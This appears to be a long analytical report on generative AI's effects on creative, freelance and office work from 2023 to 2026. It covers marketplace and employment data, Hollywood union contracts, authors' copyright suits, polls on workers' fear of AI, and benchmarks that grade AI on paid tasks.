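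The model is plausible, though this test gives it little support, and it gives freelancers a reason not to treat early gains as lasting protection. Web development, the study's main example of gains, later saw its share of Upwork posts fall by 1.98 percentage points between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, the largest drop of any category. Mobile development's share rose by 2.27 points over the same period, so clients may have moved from one kind of programming to another.

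### Freelance work after 2023

Those figures come from Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026), in *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, a joint report by OpenAI and Upwork. Both companies have a commercial interest in the idea that clients will keep hiring people alongside AI, but their report still confirms the decline in writing work. Between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2025, content-writing posts fell more than twice as fast as Upwork posts overall. Over the next year, their share of all posts fell by almost a third, from 1.84 to 1.27 percent.

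Visual work held up better. Illustration's share fell by about a ninth, from 1.24 to 1.10 percent, and graphic design's fell from 10.61 to 10.47 percent, while video and animation grew from 8.60 to 9.98 percent. The total number of jobs shrank between 2023 and 2025, so a category could keep its share in those years and still lose jobs. People also make many pictures without hiring anyone. Art and illustration accounted for 5.9 percent of the ChatGPT conversations in the report's sample.

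Chin and colleagues also found larger budgets in posts for work that involves AI, such as making and editing AI-generated video. Fixed-price budgets were about 52 percent higher than those for other posts in the same line of work, but hourly rates were only 1.5 percent higher. Freelancers who win these jobs therefore seem to get bigger projects without earning much more per hour.

The losses look worse in company spending data. In *Payrolls to Prompts*, Stevens (2026) used payment records from Ramp, an expense-management company where he works. More than half of the businesses that had paid freelance marketplaces in the second quarter of 2022 paid them nothing three years later. From late 2021 to the third quarter of 2025, the marketplaces' share of total spending fell from 0.66 to 0.14 percent, while the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85 percent.

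These businesses were in the sample because they had used freelancers in early 2022, and some would have stopped anyway once their projects ended. The AI share rose more than five times as much as the freelance share fell, so most of the new AI spending must have been for something other than replacing freelancers. Stevens estimates that the businesses most dependent on freelancers spent only 3 cents more on AI for every dollar they cut from freelance work. That suggests a large saving, but the estimate leaves out the cost of the staff who run the AI, and the data include programming and other work that isn't creative.

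### Jobs in film, publishing and the arts

American creative industries have also lost more than 200,000 regular jobs over four years, about 50,000 of them in the most recent year, according to Politano (2026) in *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class*. He finds losses of similar size and length only around the recessions of 2001 and 2008. Film and sound recording account for nearly half of the losses, and the film and television industry has shrunk by almost a third. Publishing has lost more than 70,000 jobs, while in-person entertainment is still growing.

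Politano regards that contrast as perhaps the clearest sign of AI's influence, since AI can produce a song or a video but cannot put on a concert. He also lists other causes:

- Hollywood companies have been merging, and a merged studio can cut duplicate staff.
- Producers have moved work abroad, which removes jobs from American statistics even if the number of films stays the same.
- Audiences spend more time on videos by social media creators, who are not on a studio's payroll.
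- Newspapers and magazines were cutting jobs for decades before ChatGPT.

Social media could produce the same contrast as AI, because it competes for screen time with films and magazines but largely not with concerts. Figures by occupation would help separate the causes. When a studio moves a shoot abroad, American carpenters and drivers lose work along with the artists, whereas a studio that uses an image generator for concept art still needs the carpenters.

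Otis College's *Creative Disruption* (2026) concludes that AI is not the reason California's creative economy is shrinking. The state has lost about 114,000 creative jobs since late 2022, with film, television and sound down 29.6 percent. That is close to the national rate for film and television, so moves from California to other states cannot explain much of the decline. Moves abroad or a drop in total production could explain more of it. AI may have contributed, but its share cannot be calculated from industry totals. Media companies also have reason not to disclose their use of AI, because they fear a public backlash and disclosure could weaken their copyrights.

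### Artists' pay and Adobe's job postings

Makridis's *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* uses federal wage and household surveys to compare artistic occupations with high and low exposure to language models. Pay in the more exposed occupations did not clearly fall behind after ChatGPT came out. Some estimates showed weaker employment growth, but they were uncertain and changed with the method. Hours changed more clearly than pay, perhaps because artists were trying out more versions of their work.

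The pay finding is evidence against a general collapse, but it has limits. The data run from 2017 through 2024, according to W. P. Carey School of Business' *Post-ChatGPT* (2026), so they miss the two most recent years of job losses that Politano counts. Makridis also ranked occupations by the language-model scores of Eloundou and colleagues, which are a poor measure of the competition illustrators face from Midjourney. And the average pay of the remaining artists can hold steady if those who lose their clients move into other occupations.

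Adobe is more optimistic. It reported in June 2026 that American job postings for creative professionals rose by 8 percent, from about 10,500 in September 2025 to 11,300 in April 2026. However, the September count came from Indeed and two portfolio websites, while the April count came from the data company Revelio Labs, because a policy change at Indeed forced Adobe to switch. The switch, or the time of year, could easily explain a difference of 800 postings.

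Adobe found that the share of job postings asking for AI skills rose from 10 to 15 percent. Adobe sells software to the people these employers hire, and it acknowledges that postings are not hires and that six months is too short to show a trend. Some designers told Adobe in interviews that they get fewer social media jobs because clients now generate those pictures themselves.

### Why lost freelance work may not appear in employment statistics

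Freelancers could lose much of their work without any visible effect on national employment figures. Payroll statistics count only jobs at employers, so they leave out freelancers. Household surveys include the self-employed, but an illustrator who loses 30 percent of their commissions still counts as employed.

Many marketplace freelancers also have other income, or live outside the United States. When an American company replaces a copywriter in the Philippines with ChatGPT, no American job disappears. The platform studied by Teutloff and colleagues is based in the United States, but many of its workers are in India, Pakistan, the Philippines and Eastern Europe.

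Regular employees are harder to replace with AI than freelancers because their jobs combine many tasks. A client may hire a freelancer only to write a product description, but a staff writer also attends meetings, answers emails and deals with customers. An employer who uses AI for the descriptions may keep the writer and assign more of the other work. Hui and his co-authors therefore expected AI's early effects to appear among freelancers before they reached conventional employment statistics.

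## Writers, actors and translators bargain over AI, 2023 to 2026

ChatGPT and voice-cloning software made writers, actors and translators fear losing work to AI, as illustrators already did. Screenwriters could imagine a studio getting its first draft from a chatbot and paying a person only to fix it. A studio could also scan an actor once and put the actor's face and voice into scenes the actor never played. Translators had competed with machine translation for years, but chatbots made it better and easier for clients to use on their own.

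American screenwriters and actors mostly work as employees, so their unions can legally negotiate one contract with all the big studios and call a strike if the talks fail. Self-employed illustrators would risk breaking US antitrust law if they agreed among themselves on a minimum fee. A writers' strike can also halt production across Hollywood, but when one illustrator refuses to redraw an AI picture, the client finds another illustrator.

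### Writers take the saving out of AI drafts

In its 2023 contract talks, the Writers Guild of America (WGA) demanded that only a person be able to produce "literary material", the contract's term for scripts and outlines, and that AI text not count as "source material", such as a novel that a film adapts. The studios refused and offered annual meetings about the technology, according to National Law Review's *Automating Entertainment* (2023). The screenwriter John August, who sat on the guild's negotiating committee, wrote during the strike in *My history with AI* (2023) that the wording would protect writers from AI writing or rewriting their scripts. He hoped it would also keep scripts out of the software.

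The Writers Guild of America (WGA) strike lasted from May to September 2023, and the writers won most of what they had asked for. Without the new contract's AI clauses, a studio could have a chatbot draft a thriller, hire a writer to repair it, and pay only for a rewrite, which costs less than an original screenplay. Under the contract, the chatbot's draft doesn't count, so the studio must pay and credit the writer as the first author. *Artificial Intelligence*, a WGA guide for members, also lists a requirement that companies tell writers when material they give them is AI-generated. Writers may use AI if the company agrees, but the company can't require them to.

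Studios may therefore still generate scripts with AI, and none of these clauses requires them to hire a writer. The guild won no firm terms on training, but it reserved the right to argue later that training AI on members' scripts breaks the contract or the law.

### Actors get paid for the days a replica replaces

The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, struck from July to November 2023. According to the Authors Guild's *SAG-AFTRA Agreement Establishes Important AI Safeguards*, the studios wanted to scan background actors, pay them for half a day and use the scans for any purpose. The studios disputed that description. The resulting contract has detailed rules for digital replicas, which are computer-made copies of a particular performer's voice or likeness.

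A producer needs the performer's consent to use a replica in scenes the performer didn't play. The producer must describe the use in reasonable detail, get a separate signature and ask again for each new project, with a narrow exception for series such as trilogies. The producer must also pay for the number of days it estimates the actor would have worked on the scenes, according to SAG-AFTRA's *Digital Replicas 101*. An actor who earns $2,000 a day and whose replica fills three days of scenes gets $6,000, plus any residuals (payments for reruns and streaming). Using a replica may still save the producer money on crew and sets, but it doesn't reduce the actor's pay.

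Actors who work for one flat fee under the contract's Schedule F get no extra pay when their replica appears in the same film. Background actors don't either, unless the replica plays a larger part. But a studio can't use replicas to avoid hiring the number of background actors the contract covers.

The deal's weakest point is consent. Shaan Sharma, a member of the union's national board who voted against the deal, told the Los Angeles Times that "consent at the time of employment isn't consent", because an actor who refuses may lose the job (Los Angeles Times' *SAG-AFTRA leaders defend AI protections* (2023)). SAG-AFTRA later confirmed in *A.I. Consent* (2024) that a producer may turn down someone who won't be scanned. It argued that producers had already been doing this, often on the day of the shoot, and now have to give notice. The notice is a real improvement for an actor with other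 offers, but an extra who needs the day's pay will probably still sign.

### The video-game strike and the contracts of 2026

Video-game performers work under a separate contract, and AI was the main issue in their strike from July 2024 to June 2025. The agreement that followed requires consent and disclosure for digital replicas. It also lets performers suspend their consent during a strike, so that game companies can't keep producing dialogue in strikers' voices.

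SAG-AFTRA's 2025 commercials contract was the first major one it had negotiated without a strike since 2022, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). Under the contract, SAG-AFTRA says, advertisers who generate a performance from a replica owe 1.5 times the usual session fee, and they may not train AI on performers' data without the performers' consent.

Neither the writers nor the actors went on strike over their film and television contracts in 2026. Both unions accepted four-year deals. The writers' main concern was their health fund, and their contract's only new AI clause covers training. A studio that licenses scripts for training a commercial AI system must notify the Writers Guild of America (WGA), which can then ask to discuss payment, but the WGA's summary of the contract mentions no guaranteed share of the money for writers. The actors accepted a similar clause for recorded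 performances.

The actors got more on replicas. The main changes, from Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) and the union's guide to the earlier contract, are these:

| What the studio wants to do | 2023 contract | 2026 contract |
|---|---|---|
| Use a replica it did not make itself | Consent, with pay open to negotiation | Consent, at least the minimum day rate, and residuals |
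| Have a replica speak a foreign language | No consent needed | Consent needed for films that start shooting from July 2027 |
| Cast a wholly artificial performer | Notify the union and bargain | Also show that it adds "significant additional value" |

The new contract also bars studios from using a performer's replica during a strike in which the performer could have refused to work. Producers must have a business reason for asking to scan someone, although they don't have to volunteer it.

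The dubbing rule's consent requirement protects American stars but not the foreign actors who dub them. If a star agrees to let a replica speak German, the German actor who normally dubs the star loses the job, and the contract gives that actor no say.

Most of the argument in 2026 was about artificial performers, called "synthetics" in the contract. The best-known is Tilly Norwood, a computer-generated actress that alarmed many actors in 2025. Observers expected the union to demand a "Tilly Tax", which would require a studio casting a synthetic to pay a human actor's wages into a fund. Two studio sources told TheWrap that the studios would not accept this because their use of synthetics was still hypothetical (TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*).

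The union settled for the "significant additional value" test, which the contract doesn't define. A producer must show that a synthetic performer adds such value over both a live actor and a digital replica of one. Danger alone is therefore a weak reason to use a synthetic performer, because a paid actor's replica could also do a dangerous scene. If the two sides can't agree, an arbitrator may award damages larger than the wages a human would have earned. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, expects the process to take about a month and thinks the uncertainty will itself deter studios.

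It may, until an arbitrator rules on a case. Every other producer would learn from a lenient decision what they can get away with. Chuck Slavin, a background actor, objected that the deal "normalizes the use of AI replicas and synthetic performers", as the Miami Herald reported. Members approved the deal with 91.42 percent of the vote, but only 19.25 percent of eligible members voted (TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*).

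### Journalists get two AI tools shut down

Staff journalists at Politico have gone further and gotten AI products removed after their employer launched them. Their union, the PEN Guild, represents more than 225 people at Politico and its sister publication E&E News. Its 2024 contract requires human oversight of AI, and the company must give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before introducing AI that could affect members' duties.

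Politico skipped these steps twice, when it published automatic live summaries of the 2024 Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate, and when it gave paying subscribers a tool that wrote policy reports. According to the union's account in Press Gazette, the summaries ran near the top of the homepage with no human editing, and Politico left factual errors uncorrected. The reports cited journalists by name and misstated some of their work.

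An arbitrator ruled in November 2025 that both of POLITICO's AI tools violated the contract (NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025)). After months of talks over the remedy, POLITICO agreed to shut down the report tool and not to bring back the summaries, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools* (2026).

The ruling is narrower than the union's celebration suggests. The arbitrator wrote that AI as used in these cases "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output", and a more accurate tool would weaken that reasoning. Politico would still have to give notice of a better tool and bargain over it. But the duty to bargain doesn't give the union a veto, so a company that follows the procedure could probably introduce a tool its journalists oppose.

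### Have the contracts saved jobs?

There is little evidence that the AI clauses have protected jobs. American film and television employment has fallen by almost a third in four years, and the WGA's summary of its 2026 contract mentions an "industry contraction, which has reduced the number of jobs". That doesn't prove the clauses failed, since the contraction has many other causes. The absence of synthetic film stars doesn't prove they succeeded either, if the studios weren't planning to use any. A fair test would need a difference-in-differences comparison between union productions and similar non-union ones.

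The clauses make replacement more expensive. If a studio has to pay the same daily wage for a replica as for the actor, it saves nothing on wages by using the replica. This works only where a union contract applies. Someone who makes an AI film at home and posts it on YouTube isn't bound by one, and may still draw viewers away from union productions.

The clauses that come closest to guaranteeing jobs require studios to hire a minimum number of workers. One is the rule on background actors. Another, which has little to do with AI, requires studios to employ two writers during filming on certain series, besides the showrunner who leads the writing. The 2026 contract extends this requirement to more streaming and pay-television shows. Studios can't avoid these minimums by buying better software, though they can still employ fewer people by making fewer shows.

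So far, bargaining has mainly secured notice, consent and pay. The Politico case shows that a notice requirement can matter a lot when an employer fails to meet it.

### Translators have no such contract

Most translators work freelance, and many now correct machine translations for less than they would earn translating from scratch. The screenwriters' contract rules out this arrangement for AI scripts.

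In the Society of Authors' survey of early 2024, 36 percent of translators had lost work to generative AI and 43 percent said it had reduced their income, according to The Next Web's *4 in 10 translators are losing work to AI* (2024). If both figures cover the same translators, at least 7 percent had lost income to AI without losing work to it, as would happen if their fees fell. WritersServices reported another 2024 finding, that 37 percent of translators used AI in their own work. As with the illustrators' surveys, people who had lost work had more reason to answer.

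A Belgian survey had less gloomy results. The translators' federation BKVT asked 114 members how their turnover in 2024 compared with 2023. Just over a third reported a fall, 31.6 percent no change and just under a third a rise (The Brussels Times' *More than a third of translators see their turnover decline* (2025)), so the damage was uneven. Turnover is a better measure than a guess at lost commissions, although translators who had already quit would be missing from the sample. By then 85 percent were using AI themselves.

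Some of the hardship is older than ChatGPT. *Working Conditions of Audiovisual Translators in Europe* (2026), based on survey data from 2022, found that people who translate subtitles and dubbing scripts had insecure work despite being highly educated, and that experience did little to raise their income. Conditions differed widely between countries, and the data suggested that collective organization might help. But countries with strong translators' associations may also have richer clients or better labor laws, which could explain the better conditions.

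### Authors sue over their books

Book authors can't strike against an AI company, so they have sued. Their cases depend on fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without the owner's permission.

In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic, maker of the chatbot Claude, had trained its AI on books legally under fair use. He let the authors who had sued proceed toward trial on their claim that the company had copied books from pirate websites (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Wins Right to Use Copyrighted Books to Train AI Models*, 2025). Two days later another California judge, Vince Chhabria, ruled for Meta against 13 authors because they had not shown enough evidence of harm. He stressed that his ruling did not mean Meta's training was lawful (Publishers Weekly, *Meta Wins AI Copyright Case but Judge Writes Roadmap for Authors Revenge*).

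Mary Rasenberger, who heads the Authors Guild, told NPR that the Anthropic ruling was "actually quite good" for authors (Michigan Public (2025)). Courts can award statutory damages for piracy without proof of lost income. The usual minimum is $750 per work and the maximum is $150,000. For the 482,460 books eventually at issue, damages would total between $362 million and $72 billion.

Anthropic settled the case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, for $1.5 billion. The US District Court for the Northern District of California gave final approval on July 20, 2026, in its *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). To qualify, a book had to be on a list of those Anthropic had downloaded from two pirate libraries, and its US copyright had to be registered by certain deadlines. Authors who never registered get nothing but keep their right to sue.

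Rightsholders claimed 449,731 books. The *Status Report* (2026) from the authors' lawyers, Class Counsel in Bartz v. Anthropic, puts the first payment at $2,203.56 per book after fees and costs. The Anthropic Copyright Settlement website gave the week of November 23 as the expected payment date. Anthropic owes another $450 million by September 2027, which should add about $930 per book after the remaining lawyers' fees, for a total of roughly $3,100. If a book is still in print, the publisher takes half by default, leaving the author a little under $1,600. Some publishers have claimed shares they aren't entitled to, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026).

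The Anthropic settlement doesn't pay authors for work they lose to AI. It makes one payment for each listed book, even if the author's sales are booming. A copywriter with no book on the list receives nothing, even after losing every client to a chatbot. The settlement also leaves open the main legal question, whether training AI on books is fair use. Judge Alsup's view that it is doesn't bind other judges, and no appeals court will review it in this case. Authors gave up claims over Anthropic's copying before August 25, 2025, but they can still sue over later conduct or over what Claude writes (Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026)). Anthropic must destroy the pirated files, but the deal creates no system for licensing books in future (the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *What You Need to Know About the Anthropic AI Copyright Settlement*).

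A New York case against OpenAI and Microsoft deals more directly with the fear of being replaced. The Authors Guild and novelists including John Grisham and George R.R. Martin sued in 2023. In October 2025 Judge Sidney Stein let them pursue claims over ChatGPT's output as well, after comparing its summaries of Martin's books with the originals (IPWatchdog's *OpenAI Loses Bid to Dismiss Multi-District Class Action Over ChatGPT Outputs* (2025)). In September 2026 both sides asked Stein to rule without a trial. The authors argue that AI-written books are flooding the market and replacing human ones, according to Authors Guild (2026). Chhabria found too little evidence of this kind of harm in the Meta case.

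In October 2026 the Hollywood writers', actors' and directors' unions filed a brief supporting The New York Times in its related suit against the same two companies. The brief argued that AI developers had trained on their members' work without consent. The writers' and actors' new contracts give their unions notice when a studio sells a license for such training and the right to discuss the deal, including any payment, but do not guarantee a share of the money.

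## Fear reaches office workers and professionals, 2023 to 2026

The polling company Gallup has asked American workers since 2017 whether they worry that technology will soon make their jobs obsolete. The series began before ChatGPT and the image generators, so it provides a baseline. Between 2017 and 2021, the share who worried stayed between 13 and 17 percent. It was 22 percent in August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT came out, and 20 percent in 2025. In August 2026 it reached 27 percent (Saad, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, 2026), a new high (dpa-AFX, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs To Technology*, 2026).

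### Graduates start to worry

The rise in 2023 came almost entirely from college graduates. Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Technology Making Their Jobs Obsolete* reports that worry among graduates rose from 8 percent in 2021 to 20 percent in 2023, while among workers without a degree it stayed at about 24 percent. Lydia Saad, who runs Gallup's US social research, told Marketplace (2023) that workers without degrees had always been more anxious, with robots in warehouses and on assembly lines to worry about. Gallup links the increase among graduates to software that writes text and computer code. But it did not ask the question in 2022, so the poll can't show whether the increase began with ChatGPT or some months earlier.

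Lower-paid people were also more likely to be worried. According to America's New Majority Project's *Replaced by a Machine?*, 27 percent of people earning less than $100,000 were worried in 2023, compared with 17 percent of those earning more. Worry had also grown faster in the lower-paid group. The newly worried were therefore probably graduates on ordinary salaries, although this can't be proved from separate results for education and pay.

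By 2026 graduates may have become more frightened than other workers. In a May 2026 poll for CNBC, SurveyMonkey (2026) found that 25 percent of graduates felt less secure in their jobs because of AI, compared with 16 percent of other workers. Five years earlier, in Gallup's poll, graduates had been only a third as likely as others to worry. Some of this reversal must come from the wording, because Gallup asks about technology in general and SurveyMonkey asked only about AI. A forklift driver who fears a warehouse robot might therefore report that worry only to Gallup.

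Younger workers worry more than older ones. *民调：超四分之一美国人担心因科技发展而失去工作* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik on the latest Gallup poll, puts the share who worry at 34 percent for ages 18 to 44 and 19 percent for ages 45 and over. In 2023 the figures were 28 percent for ages 18 to 34, 23 percent for ages 35 to 54 and 13 percent for ages 55 and over. The age groups differ too much for a direct comparison, but the pattern is the same.

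Sputnik reports a sample of 1,200 adults, but only those with jobs can answer about their own job. If 600 respondents had jobs each year, the margin of error on a change between two years would be about five points. In that case, the seven-point rise since 2025 is probably real, but the earlier drop from 22 to 20 percent could easily be due to chance.

Some of the increase may reflect a poor job market more than AI. Between 2021 and 2023, technology was the only one of Gallup's six job worries to grow by a statistically significant amount. But since 2023, worry about layoffs has risen from 20 to 24 percent, nearly as much as worry about technology. In SurveyMonkey's poll, 42 percent of workers named the economy as the biggest threat to their job security, and only 17 percent named AI.

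Graduates are also more pessimistic about hiring than workers without degrees. In another Gallup survey, covered by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) in March, 19 percent of workers with a degree thought it was a good time to find a quality job, compared with 35 percent of those without. The newspaper suggests the likely reason is weak hiring in fields such as software and advertising. Brown and Rothschild (2026) report in *Concern about finding a job is spiking* that public concern that people who want work cannot find it was rising sharply by October. They think fear of AI may already be lowering Americans' confidence.

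### My job and everyone's jobs

Far more people expect AI to destroy jobs in general than fear for their own. In June 2026, the Pew Research Center asked 3,488 U.S. adults how AI would affect the number of jobs in the country over the next 20 years. McClain and Park (2026) report in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* that 71 percent expected fewer jobs, up from 64 percent in 2024. Only 5 percent expected more. Pew Research Center (2026) puts the margin of error for the whole sample at 1.8 points, so the increase is too large to be chance.

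Other polls give a wide range of figures. Prenori (2026), in *Most US Workers Fear Obsolescence In AI Era*, describes a survey by ETS, a nonprofit organization that develops educational tests. LatestLY reports on a separate Gallup survey of the workforce from February 2026, and SmarterX, an AI training company, surveyed more than 2,100 professionals. With the questions in paraphrase, the results are:

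| What people said | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AI will lead to fewer American jobs over 20 years | 71% of adults | McClain and Park |
| I fear becoming obsolete in the future workforce | 58% of workers | Prenori |
| I worry that technology will soon make my job obsolete | 27% of workers | Saad |
| I am concerned about AI's impact on my own role | 20% of professionals | SmarterX |
| AI makes my job feel less secure | 19% of workers | SurveyMonkey |
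| My job will probably disappear within five years | 18% of workers | LatestLY |

The first and last rows are consistent. Suppose everyone believed that AI would eliminate one job in ten over 20 years. They would all tell Pew that they expect fewer jobs, but on average they would put the risk to their own job at 10 percent, and hardly anyone would say they were likely to lose it.

The time frame also matters, because older workers may expect to retire before AI shrinks their profession. In Pew's survey, people aged 50 to 64 were about as likely to expect fewer jobs (72 percent) as people under 30 (73 percent). But in Gallup's survey, older workers were much less worried about their own jobs.

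People can also worry about losing their jobs without thinking it likely. A programmer who sees a one-in-five chance of losing her job within five years has good reason to worry, but would probably say no if a pollster asked whether she was likely to lose it. That may be why Gallup's two surveys give different figures, 27 and 18 percent.

The ETS figure of 58 percent is the easiest to misread. The survey question gives no time frame, and workers who feared becoming obsolete mostly said they lacked experience with AI, automation or data tools. They could keep their jobs and still feel their skills were out of date, so the figure does not measure the share of Americans who think AI will take their job.

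Pew asked people in 37 countries how AI would affect the number of jobs, and in 34 of them more people expected it to reduce jobs than to add them, according to TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026). Only South Korea and Australia, both at 76 percent, had a larger share of people expecting fewer jobs than the United States. Across all the countries, a median of 46 percent expected fewer jobs, 9 percent expected more, 13 percent expected little difference, and 25 percent were unsure.

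Unsure answers explain part of the gap between the United States and the median country. Without them, the share expecting fewer jobs is about 83 percent in the United States and roughly 68 percent in the median country, which narrows the gap from 25 points to about 15. The median-country figure is rough because the medians for the different answers may come from different countries. In many middle-income countries, richer and better-educated people were more likely to expect job losses, largely because fewer of them were unsure.

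Euronews' *Fear of AI job losses now outweighs hope of new jobs* (2026) appeared two days after Pew published these results and describes a worldwide study with the same main finding. That study is probably Pew's, so the article should not count as separate evidence. If so, the "now" in the headline is misleading, because Pew had asked the question before only in the United States. The survey doesn't show whether people in the other 36 countries have become more afraid.

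### Did fear move from one occupation to the next?

None of these polls shows that fear spread from illustrators to writers and then to office workers and programmers. To show that, a pollster would have had to ask people in each occupation the same question every year, starting before 2022. Gallup's sample is far too small to compare occupations. If it includes 600 workers, only about six would come from an occupation that employs 1% of workers.

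SurveyMonkey compared industries only once, in May 2026, when 37 percent of technology workers felt less secure because of AI, compared with 25 percent in finance and business services and 9 percent in construction and the skilled trades. ETS likewise found more fear among technology workers (74 percent) and finance workers (73 percent) than among workers overall. One would expect both groups to worry once AI could write code and analyze spreadsheets, but the figures don't show when they began to.

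The usual order therefore rests on separate reports about the artists' protests of 2022, the Hollywood strikes of 2023, and the worries of mathematicians in 2026. These reports show when a group organized or when journalists noticed it, but some of its members may have been afraid long before. Gallup's results suggest that much of the fear spread at once. By August 2023, when the screenwriters were still on strike, worry had more than doubled among graduates as a whole.

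The order in which general unease about AI grew is clearer by age. Among Americans over 30, most of the increase in the share who were more concerned than excited about AI came between 2021 and 2023. Among those under 30, the share kept rising, from 42 percent in 2023 to 55 percent in 2026, according to McClain and Park. However, Pew asked about AI in daily life, so these figures include people who worry about privacy or fake videos but not about work.

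### Learning AI, or changing employer

Most workers say they are responding by learning. In the ETS survey, 71 percent of American workers were developing new skills, and 78 percent thought job security would require constant adaptation. In Gallup's February survey, about half of workers used AI once a year or not at all. If the two samples are comparable, at least about a fifth of workers (71 + 50 − 100 = 21 percent) were developing new skills while hardly using AI, so they can't have been learning much about it.

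Using AI doesn't reliably calm people either. SurveyMonkey found that among workers who used it daily or weekly, 27 percent felt more secure because of it and 24 percent felt less secure, compared with 19 percent of all workers who felt less secure. Frequent users may have a better idea of what AI can do, or they may be more likely to hold jobs it threatens. A course in prompting may therefore improve people's work without reducing their fear of losing their jobs.

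Nearly one in four professionals may quit over AI failures, according to Human Resources Director's *Nearly 1 in 4 professionals may quit over AI failures* (2026), which covers a Thomson Reuters study of organizations struggling to get real value from AI. That sounds more like frustration with bad management than fear of replacement, and people who say they may quit often stay.

The job market gives them a reason to stay. In December 2025, Americans put their average chance of finding a job if they lost their current one at 43.1 percent, the lowest since the Federal Reserve Bank of New York began asking in 2013. Fortune (2026) reports that confidence was lowest among people over 60, people without a college degree and people on lower incomes. A frightened accountant who doubts she could find another job may keep quiet and stay, so she would not appear in counts of resignations.

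### Leaving the profession

A few people do leave their professions. SmarterArticles' *Mass AI Job Losses Have Not Arrived* (2026) summarizes two newspaper reports about them, one in The Guardian on November 6, 2026, and one in Canada's Globe and Mail ten days earlier. The Guardian spoke to a software engineer, identified as Chris, who had joined the police in a large East Coast city. Chris had not lost the engineering job, but said that AI had taken much of the thinking and the fun out of coding and that corporate work no longer felt secure. Vanessa Hsia, 30, left public relations after nearly a decade to study comparative literature. A former advertising producer now acts and works as a barista.

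In Canada, Jim O'Quinn, 54, left graphic design in 2023 and started a personal-training business. Eugene Kuznietsov, 34, used to help websites rank higher in search results. He left that work partly because of AI and now co-owns a company that installs glass doors and windows. "That field is dead," he said of marketing. He uses Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for much of the new company's administration and says it cuts his costs.

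Fear of AI was rarely the only reason. Hsia also described burnout and an industry that valued quantity over quality. Tilo's *Burnout is pushing office workers toward trade careers* (2026) gives burnout as the main explanation. The Canadian Press' *Thinking of leaving your desk job and entering the trades?* (2026) cites fear of AI and heavy government investment in the skilled trades as reasons they have become more attractive in Canada.

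It is also unclear whether all of them were leaving shrinking occupations. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects employment of software developers to grow by 10 percent between 2025 and 2035. Such projections have often been wrong, and Chris also disliked what the work had become, which more job openings would not fix. O'Quinn left design when the number of freelance design jobs had barely fallen worldwide, but he may have been right about his own clients.

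### How common are these exits?

Nobody knows how many people are retraining because of AI. Yoder (2026), in *Fearing AI, young workers retrain for hands-on jobs*, writes that researchers have produced "scant information" on the question, and the Guardian warned that its cases were individual stories and not evidence of an exodus.

Surveys mostly measure intentions. In late 2025, the job site FlexJobs surveyed more than 3,000 white-collar professionals in North America, and over 60 percent said they would consider moving to a skilled trade for more stability. That figure could include people who had given the idea only passing thought. In a February 2026 report by the payroll company BorderlessAI, 46 percent of working Canadians thought AI would affect their long-term career plans, which could mean anything from taking a weekend course to changing professions.

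Applications to Teachers of Tomorrow, an American program that trains people to teach, rose by 30 percent in 2026. Its chief executive told Yoder that many of the newcomers had feared AI would eliminate their previous jobs. If that fear explained the whole increase, it accounted for 23 percent of the 2026 applications (30 of every 130), though the share could be higher if applications made for other reasons fell. But teaching was already attracting more people. Enrollment at Teach for America, which places recent graduates in schools, grew by 43 percent from 2022 to 2025, while Gallup's measure of worry fell slightly during the last two of those years.

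Reports from colleagues can make departures look more common than they are. *A growing number of scientists, engineers and tech workers have seen colleagues* (Hale, 2026) describes professionals whose coworkers left after AI changed their work. If one person left every team of ten in a company, 90 percent of the original staff could report a colleague's departure, although only 10 percent had left.

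## Which office and programming tasks AI does, 2023 to 2026

Office workers and programmers can partly check their fears against what AI already does in their jobs. Researchers have studied this by grading AI's work on set tasks, by comparing people who work with AI to those who work without it, and by examining records of what people ask AI to do. The results differ a lot. AI can pass a test and still slow down an expert, and people may rarely use it for a task it does well.

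### Grading AI on paid work

The best-known test of AI on office work is OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including law, accounting and software development. Each task has a request, often with files attached, and takes an expert seven hours on average. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the AI's work with the professional's, without being told which was which.

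In 2025 the best model in the study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human in 47.6 percent of comparisons. OpenAI later reported 70.9 percent for its GPT-5.2 and 83 percent for GPT-5.4, which came out in March 2026.

A score of 83 percent doesn't mean AI can do 83 percent of a lawyer's job. Each request contains everything the AI needs to know, whereas office workers often spend much of their time finding that out. The tasks also leave out conversations with colleagues and work in a company's own software. The grading is partly a matter of taste, since two experts agreed on the same comparison only 71 percent of the time.

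*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses bigger projects and a stricter standard. Most of its 240 projects came from freelancers who sold the researchers samples of their past work, in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files and has to deliver the whole project. Human evaluators pass the result only if it is at least as good as the freelancer's and a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

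The highest automation rate was 2.5 percent in October 2025. Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1 percent by July 2026, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 percent in November, according to Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026). The rate thus doubled four times in 13 months. It can double only once more before it reaches 100 percent, so the past pace is a poor guide to when AI will complete the remaining projects.

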